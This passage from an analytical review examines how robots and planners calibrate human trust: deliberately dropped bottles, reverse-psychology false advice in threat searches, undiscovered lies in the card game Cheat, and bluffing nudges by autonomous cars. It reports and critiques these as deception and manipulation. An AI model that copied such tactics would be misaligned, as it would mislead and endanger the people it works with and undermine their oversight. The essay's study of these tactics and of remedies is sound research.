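Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the second premise in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Participants were not told that an operator controlled the arm and staged the failures. Before each video, they bet 2 dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. This gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

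When the arm failed to grip the bottle and pushed it instead, the average score fell by 3.40. It fell by 2.46 when the arm froze and by 0.67 when the arm put a stapler in the trash. The differences between kinds of failure just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). Fumbling the bottle seems to be a good way for a robot to look incompetent when it needs to.

The effect did not last. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95 per cent of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People who had seen a failure without an immediate recovery were still slightly less confident than the rest (3.88 against 4.58). A robot that fails on purpose should therefore reach for the glass straight afterwards, as the one in the simulation does. It also can't win back the lost points by trying the bottle again, because the trust score did not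 fall when the arm fumbled and then succeeded in the same video.

These participants were betting on another bottle, not a glass, and they could not intervene. A dropped bottle is a good reason to doubt a robot with something more fragile, but the study did not measure how much it increases that doubt.

Repeated errors do not always keep trust low. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) studied robots that bathed people in bed or fed them. In the bathing task, younger adults' trust fell when the errors began but returned to its starting level while the errors continued. In the feeding task, their trust stayed lower. If people get used to harmless errors, deliberately dropping a third bottle may lower trust less than dropping the first.

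In an earlier study, Mirnig, Giuliani and Tscheligi also programmed faults into a robot to see whether people would rate it differently from one that made no errors. In all such experiments, the researchers decide when the robot fails, rather than letting the robot choose based on how much the person seems to trust it.

### Cheaper signals

Chen and colleagues justify the dropped bottles by pointing out that their arm cannot speak. Their task also doesn't let it ask for help, as the shelf-collecting robot does, or decline an object. These limits are specific to their arm and the task's rules, and even a robot without speech can show people what it cannot do.

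*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018), presented at the same Chicago conference as the first trust-POMDP, describes a way to do this with movement. The robot's hand stays at the point where the task fails, while the rest of the arm imitates the movement the hand would have made. If a cup is too heavy, the robot keeps hold of it, raises and lowers its elbow, and repeats the motion twice. A program finds these movements, usually within seconds.

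In a study with 120 people, 95 per cent correctly identified the robot's goal from these movements, compared with 60 per cent when the robot repeated the failing action. They also understood the cause of the failure better, rated the robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again. Repeating the failure was a poor way to explain the limitation. However, the method does not cover grasping failures, such as a gripper dropping a wine glass.

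In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), including Harold Soh, one of the creators of the trust-POMDP, describe a signal that would work for the glass. Instead of a single level of trust, their model keeps a running count of successes and failures for each kind of object, which represents what the person believes the robot can do. The robot may choose a "failure action", which affects the person's belief in the same way as a real failure. In practice, the robot hovers over the item it cannot pick up and doesn't have to fail.

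The robot also earns a reward for the accuracy of the person's beliefs, equal to the overlap between the person's estimate and the truth. Suppose a person thinks the arm succeeds with glasses 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The overlap is 0.1 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.3 out of a possible 1. Hovering over the glass would raise the overlap. Dropping bottles would reduce the overlap for bottles, because the person would come to underrate the robot's ability to handle them (own calculation).

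Lee and colleagues tested the model on 28 people and analysed data from 24. Each person collected items on a shopping list with a real robot that could not pick up small sweets. Over the last three of five rounds, teams scored significantly more with this robot than with one that had no model of capabilities (p = 0.002), and people ended up trusting it more (p = 0.037). The two robots differed in several ways, so the hovering may not have caused these results. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the third premise, because a silent robot communicated its limits without breaking or dropping anything, and people trusted it more at the end.

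The table-clearing model understates how useful honest signals are, because it assumes that people's confidence in the robot always falls for the glass and the bottles together. With real people, hovering over the glass could lower their confidence about the glass, where it is too high, without lowering it for the bottles.

### People who suspect or find out

The fourth premise relies on the trust-POMDP's assumption that the person does not suspect deception. Someone who realizes the robot dropped the bottle on purpose might conclude that it is capable and let it take the glass, which then probably breaks. Or they might reason that a robot with the same goal as theirs would give up points only to make them step in, and stop it. In that case dropping the bottle still works, but only as a signal, and hovering over the glass would send the same signal and lose fewer points.

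The more often the robot fails on purpose, the more likely people are to realize it. If trust recovers after a couple of successes, as it did in the betting study, the robot has to drop bottles again before the next glass. Someone who shares a kitchen with it may notice that it only drops things just before it gets to a glass. People already consider a robot's motives. When the arm put a marker in a mug instead of putting the bottle in the trash, some participants told Violette and colleagues that it had disobeyed, rather than that it was incapable.

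*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how people react when they find out that a robot failed on purpose. In the experiment, 44 students followed a virtual guide, either a robot or a human soldier, through an area with hidden explosives. In each of two missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide then explained in one mission that its sensor had been too weak, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger.

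The students rated the guide's benevolence, meaning its concern for their interests, on a five-point scale. When the guide blamed its sensor, the average fell from 3.8 before the explosion to 3.1 after it, then returned to 3.8. When the guide admitted making a choice, the average fell from 4.0 to 3.2, then to 2.7. Ratings of ability partly recovered in both cases. The results did not differ between the robot and the human.

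A robot that admitted to dropping bottles on purpose might therefore regain some of its reputation for skill and lose some for good will. A model with one trust value cannot represent both changes. But the guide had put the students in danger to save time, whereas the robot drops bottles to protect the person's own glass, which people might forgive more easily. This experiment also didn't test how people react when they learn that a robot failed in order to lower their trust.

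### Whether it is acceptable

In its favour, the deception serves a goal the person shares, a sealed bottle can fall without harm, and the person still makes the final decision about the glass. The main objection is that they make it on false evidence. Chen and colleagues write that the robot calibrates trust to its capabilities, but this is true only for the glass. The person now also believes that the robot can't carry bottles, and may clear the next table alone. A plan that ends when the first table is empty doesn't include this effect.

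*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) asked 498 people to judge one of three kinds of deception, based on a classification by the philosopher John Danaher. A robot can misrepresent the outside world, pretend to have a capacity it lacks, or conceal one it has, as when it drops bottles it could carry. People found concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least, and they often held others, such as the designers, responsible. However, the study used a different story for each kind of deception, so the stories may partly explain the disapproval. The study also notes that a more important norm, such as preventing harm, can justify a deception.

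That defence is weak when an honest signal would prevent the same harm. Mazzola and colleagues argue that the way to correct excessive trust is to make the robot's behaviour understandable, including through its movements, so that people's trust is justified. Hovering over the glass meets this standard, but dropping the bottles on purpose does not.

Deliberate errors may be easier to justify when people are unlikely to understand a robot's limits in other ways. *Trust Calibration Through Intentional Errors* (Geiskkovitch and Young, 2023) proposes them for robots that work with young children, who may trust robots too much. Such a robot could give wrong answers, respond slowly or recover from its errors in ways that draw attention to its limits. This is still a research agenda, and the method has not yet been tested. Designers could tell adults in advance that the robot sometimes fails on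 purpose. This would remove much of the deception, but people might then dismiss a real failure as deliberate.

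## When the plan manipulates the person

The robot that drops bottles is bad at handling glass, so its team does better when people trust it less. But a planner can also increase its reward by lowering trust in a robot that is good at its job, because the reward in a trust-POMDP counts only task outcomes. If people with little trust behave predictably, the robot can plan around them just as it plans around people who trust it. If a few pieces of bad advice are also enough to lower trust, the planner will lower it whenever that increases the reward.

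The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that people who distrust the robot will behave in ways it can use. If they stop the robot instead, the team loses points, and the planner has a reason to keep trust high.

### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if changing that person can raise its reward. A trust-POMDP always has this incentive, because the robot's actions affect trust and trust affects the reward. A system has intent, in the paper's sense, if it takes the effect of its behaviour into account when it plans, whether or not it has a mind. A robot that moves bottles first to win trust meets both conditions, and so does one that drops them.

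Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the attempt to change them. If someone knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when the person accepts it and coercion when they do not. Harm is hard to measure because it depends on how the person would have fared without the system.

A practical test for manipulation in a trust-POMDP is whether a move would still work if the person knew the reason for it. Moving the bottles first to show the robot's skill passes, because a person who knows the reason can still take three safe bottles as evidence. Dropping them to look clumsy fails, because a person who knows the drops are deliberate learns nothing about the robot's grip. But true evidence can also mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants to keep somebody off a plane tells them about real recent crashes. Three safe bottles would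 mislead in a similar way if the robot usually broke glasses.

One tactic described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* is to make someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. A planner can do the reverse and make people doubt the robot, even if its designer didn't intend this. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation that designers build into a robot's goals from manipulation that emerges as a by-product. It describes the risk as greatest in long-term interaction, but in simulation 15 encounters are enough for manipulation to occur.

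### People who do the opposite

Guo and colleagues simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. With the study's weights, the team loses 110 points if the person meets a threat without gear and 61 with gear. At a safe site, the team loses 50 points with gear and 6 without (own calculation). After each search, the person learns whether the advice was right, and their trust changes according to the Beta model.

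The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the advice and decides alone, using a danger report from before the mission. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises, so someone told to wear the gear goes without it. They support the second model with research on how people treat each other, not on how they treat robots.

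Suppose trust is 0.2 and the scan shows a dangerous site. If the robot recommends the gear, the person wears it one time in five. If it recommends going without, they wear it four times in five. They then find the threat, see that the advice was wrong and trust the robot less, so the same trick is even more likely to work at the next site.

If trust is t, the robot can get the action it wants with probability

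max(t, 1 − t)

A person is least useful to the robot at t = 0.5, when they are undecided about it. The planner gains by moving trust in either direction, but lowering it is faster because a failure counts twice as much as a success. With α = β = 75, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.53, while one failure lowers it to 0.44 (own calculation). The planner therefore starts giving false advice even to people whose trust is slightly above 0.5.

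False advice meant to protect a person can instead harm them. When trust is 0.33, one person in three follows the advice and enters a dangerous site without gear.

Under the ignore-advice model, the robot can't use reverse psychology, and the planner gives honest advice. High trust is also more valuable, because the robot's scan is more accurate than the report. But when Guo and colleagues made the planner treat the report as the better source, low trust became more valuable, so the planner can still have a reason to lower trust.

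### The price of a trust-seeking reward

To correct the planner, Guo and colleagues add a bonus to the task reward Rₘ at each site k:

Rₜ(k) = Rₘ(k) + λ(k) if the advice proves right, and Rₘ(k) otherwise

The weight λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)) shrinks during the mission. It is 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 0.1 at the last (own calculation). This strongly favors honesty early on, when trust can still help at later sites, but at the last site the robot may still mislead a distrustful person.

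They ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of reward, assumed model and actual behaviour. These are the average scores with an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Robot assumes that people | Score if they do the opposite | Score if they ignore advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | do the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
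| Task only | ignore advice | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| With bonus | do the opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| With bonus | ignore advice | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

With people who really do the opposite, the bonus lowers the score from −768 to −833 and raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. That 65-point loss is roughly the penalty for one and a half wrong decisions about gear (own calculation). Even with the bonus, trust ends barely higher than it began. When initial trust is 0.67, the bonus lowers the score by only 3 points and raises final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

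Without the bonus, the robot scores better with people who distrust it at the start (−768) than with people who trust it (−798). A better scanner leaves distrustful people with slightly less trust (0.22 compared with 0.24), presumably because the robot must be able to identify the right answer to give the wrong one reliably.

A wrong assumption about people lowers the robot's score more than the bonus does. A robot that expects people to do the opposite of what it advises, when they actually ignore its advice, scores −809 when it could have scored −711. The reverse mistake lowers the score by 110 points. The bonus improves the score under the first mistake from −809 to −763, because more of the robot's advice is honest.

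A designer who doesn't know how distrustful people behave can more simply assume that they ignore advice. A robot built on this assumption stays honest, and it scores higher on the task than both robots that assume people do the opposite of what they are advised, as long as fewer than 47 per cent of people actually do so (own calculation). The case for manipulation therefore depends on contrary people being about as common as indifferent ones, and we can't learn from these simulations whether they are.

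Guo and colleagues also warn that manipulation may eventually lead people to stop using the robot. The planner cannot account for this, because its mission ends at site 15 and trust has no value after that.

### Why a trusting person is easy to exploit

In the search missions, the robot and the person want the same thing. The plates game from Losey and Sadigh, in which each player would rather the other did the carrying, shows what can happen when they don't. The robot can model a person who is unsure of its goal in four ways:

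- The conservative robot acts as if the person already knew its goal, so it never tries to exploit their uncertainty.
- The optimistic robot assumes that it can make the person believe anything. It brings no plates and expects the person to bring all four.
- The third robot assumes a rational person, who is alert to tricks.
- The fourth assumes a trusting person, who takes its actions at face value.

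The robot loses θu² points for carrying u plates in one round, and each player gains a point for every plate on the table. A robot that isn't trying to mislead anyone brings two plates per round when θ is below 1/3 and one when θ is between 1/3 and 1. In the example, θ is actually 0.2, but the robot brings only one plate. A trusting person who started with no opinion about θ concludes that it is between 1/3 and 1, or 2/3 on average, and brings two plates in the next round.

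A rational person knows that a robot with θ as low as 1/7 might try the same trick, so their estimate of θ is lower, at 4/7. This is still above 1/3, so the trick works on them too.

Compared with the conservative robot, the one that exploits trust gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2. The table ends up with three plates instead of four. The person mistakenly treats the single plate as evidence without asking why the robot chose to provide it, and in the trust-POMDP everyone is modeled as making this mistake.

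Misleading people does not always leave them worse off. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot that assumed the person trusted it first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over, and both had lower costs than with the conservative or optimistic robot. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table away could waste effort.

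In a test of this idea, ten people used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum. One robot always helped, while the other began by unbalancing the pendulum. The second robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model instead of computing a plan. People did significantly more of the work with the second robot (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05).

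People felt they understood the two robots about equally well, but their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. This was one of its goals in both cases, so people had been misled without noticing. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can hold back a patient's recovery. A patient could agree in advance to be misled, which would make it much closer to persuasion.

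### Paying for correct advice

The shrinking bonus reduces manipulation, but nothing limits how many task points the robot may give up for it. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* adds such a limit. The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss, ε, and the robot receives an extra reward at each step of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a score for the current state, here proportional to the person's running total of good experiences. Most of these extra rewards cancel out over a mission. Apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, what remains is a bonus of ε/N for each correct recommendation, where N is the number of sites (own calculation). All the bonuses together cannot exceed ε, so the robot never gives up more than ε discounted task points to earn them.

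In the simulation, the scan of the first site put the danger at 6 per cent, so the honest advice was to go without gear. With ε = 0, the robot gave false advice when trust was below about 0.5. With ε = 30 it was honest with more people, and with ε = 300 it was honest in most cases. But 300 points is a loose limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. The best-scoring missions above with distrustful people who do the opposite lost an average of about 51 points per site. At that rate, even an endless mission would lose only about 510 points after discounting (own calculation).

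The robot gets both of these rewards for being right, which is safer than rewarding it for being trusted, because a reward for trust would also reward misleading ways of raising it. High trust also doesn't prove that a robot is working towards the person's goals. In simulations for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), sharing the person's values helped a robot gain trust only when the task was risky. At low risk, even robots with different values could be highly trusted.

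### Deception that nobody discovers

*ToP-ToM* uses a theory of mind, a model of what another person believes, to decide when trust should count in the reward. It tests this in the card game Cheat, in which players lie about the cards they put down. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises its human partner on whether to challenge. The partner does not know that the robot has this information. The robot learned from 8,000 simulated games, and the partner was also simulated.

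One version of the robot learned only to help the team win. A second also received a reward for trust at all times, and the ToP-ToM version received it only when estimated trust was below 0.5. The table shows how often the partner made the right call and how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology:

| | Team reward only | Trust always counts | ToP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right calls at low trust | 73% | 54% | 42% |
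| Right calls overall | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| Reverse psychology when the opponent cheats | 3,484 | 1,338 | 192 |
| Reverse psychology when the opponent is honest | 454 | 1,547 | 1,468 |

The ToP-ToM robot used reverse psychology 58 per cent less often than the robot that planned only to win (own calculation). Its partner made fewer right calls, because honest advice leads to wrong calls when the person tends to do the opposite. This was especially so at low trust, where even random advice led to 53 per cent right calls.

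The last two rows are less reassuring. If the opponent is cheating and the robot advises against a challenge, a distrustful partner challenges anyway, sees the cards turned face up and learns that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest and the robot recommends a challenge, a distrustful partner does nothing, so the cards stay face down and the partner doesn't learn that the advice was false. The trust reward made this second trick more than three times as common, and the trick accounts for 88 per cent of the remaining reverse psychology (own calculation).

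The researchers regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. It is a bad balance in terms of covertness, because the robot has mostly stopped giving the false advice that its partner could discover. A reward based on trust penalizes a lie only if the lie lowers trust, whereas a reward for correct advice would also penalize lies that the partner can't discover.

A designer could also remove the planner's incentive to change trust. Carroll and colleagues describe hiding an incentive by having the system plan with a deliberately wrong model, in which its actions do not affect the part of the person it should leave alone. A trust-POMDP could still track trust from the person's interventions but plan as if its actions could not change that trust.

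How much performance the robot loses depends on the task. In the earlier example with a bottle and a glass, this robot would have no reason to start with the bottle and could lose 0.57 points. The shelf-collecting robot would lose almost nothing, because immediate reward already explains when it asks for help. The method also rules out honest trust-building, which is a serious drawback if the robot's main problem is that people underrate it.

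### Signals that the driver knows about

In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) try to influence drivers openly. They use Bayesian persuasion, a method from economics in which the sender of a signal commits in advance to a public rule for sending it. The receiver knows the rule and the sender's aims, and can still find it sensible to respond.

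In one example, a self-driving car and a human driver reach a junction at the same time. The car intends to go in 20 per cent of these encounters. The driver takes care only if they think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the car will go, and otherwise drives on recklessly. The car can signal by nudging forward. Under the public rule, it always nudges when it intends to go and sometimes nudges when it intends to stop.

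Trust in this model is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the driver gives to the signal instead of to their earlier belief. With a trust of 0.6, the car can still convince the driver even if it also nudges in 22 per cent of the cases in which it will stop. It then nudges in about 38 per cent of all encounters, and the driver takes care each time. If the car nudged only when it was going to proceed, the driver would take care in response to a nudge in 20 per cent of encounters. Below a trust of 0.25, no signal can persuade the driver (own calculation), and the car should give way.

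Peng and colleagues size the nudge so that a driver who interprets it by intuition reaches the same belief as one who knows the official rule. This credibility condition gives a nudge of 1.64 units for a trust of 0.6. A car that wrongly assumed full trust would nudge by only 1.45 units, fail to persuade the driver and go anyway. In the simulation, this caused collisions in 20.3 per cent of encounters, while the correctly sized nudge caused none.

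This passes the test of openness only if drivers know the rule, including that the car sometimes bluffs. About 47 per cent of the nudges are bluffs, made by a car that is going to stop. Under the study's scoring, the driver earns an average of 0.45 points per encounter with this rule and would earn 0.8 if every nudge were honest (own calculation). The model also treats trust as known and fixed, but a real driver who noticed the bluffing might give the nudges less weight. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people.

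### Keeping drivers unsure

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports that existing methods for influencing people work for the first few encounters, after which people learn to avoid or ignore the robot. This weakens the premise that a robot can easily change people, at least over a long period. It also gives designers a reason to make robots less predictable.

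The controller in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, from July 2026, makes this choice explicit for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If the driver is sure that the car will give way, they speed up and block it. If they are unsure, they tend to yield. The cost that the controller minimizes is

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost is low when the driver is uncertain about the car, and the trust cost is low when the driver can predict it. The car minimises only the influence cost when β = 1 and only the trust cost when β = 0. An adaptive version chooses between the two costs at each merge. It uses the influence cost if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded or if the driver seems to expect it to yield, and the trust cost otherwise.

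Thirty people tested the three versions with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. Each person drove 20 merges in a row with every version, in a balanced order, and rated it on seven-point scales. The median ratings were:

| | Trust only | Adaptive | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car's safety | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the influence-only version (p = 0.0128, below the corrected threshold of 0.0167). The adaptive version also held drivers back significantly more than the trust-only version (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence-only version (p = 0.811). But people found it harder to anticipate than the trust-only version (median ratings of 4 and 6). Its trust rating was 3, which is below the middle of the scale.

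This evidence is better than that for the other remedies, since the reward bonuses, ToP-ToM and the nudging car were tested only in simulation. The researchers also ran the adaptive version on a real car. It merged successfully in repeated encounters with a human driver, but they report no trust ratings from that test.

It remains unclear whether the car has to be unpredictable to influence drivers. They might also make room for a predictable, assertive car because they know it will merge. When the researchers simulated such a car, drivers were as unwilling to yield as they were with the trust-only car. The researchers concluded that influence comes from unpredictability rather than assertiveness. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the car stayed predictable, so the result partly follows from those rules. The user study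 did not include a predictable, assertive car. If real drivers make room for one, the car could influence them without hiding anything.
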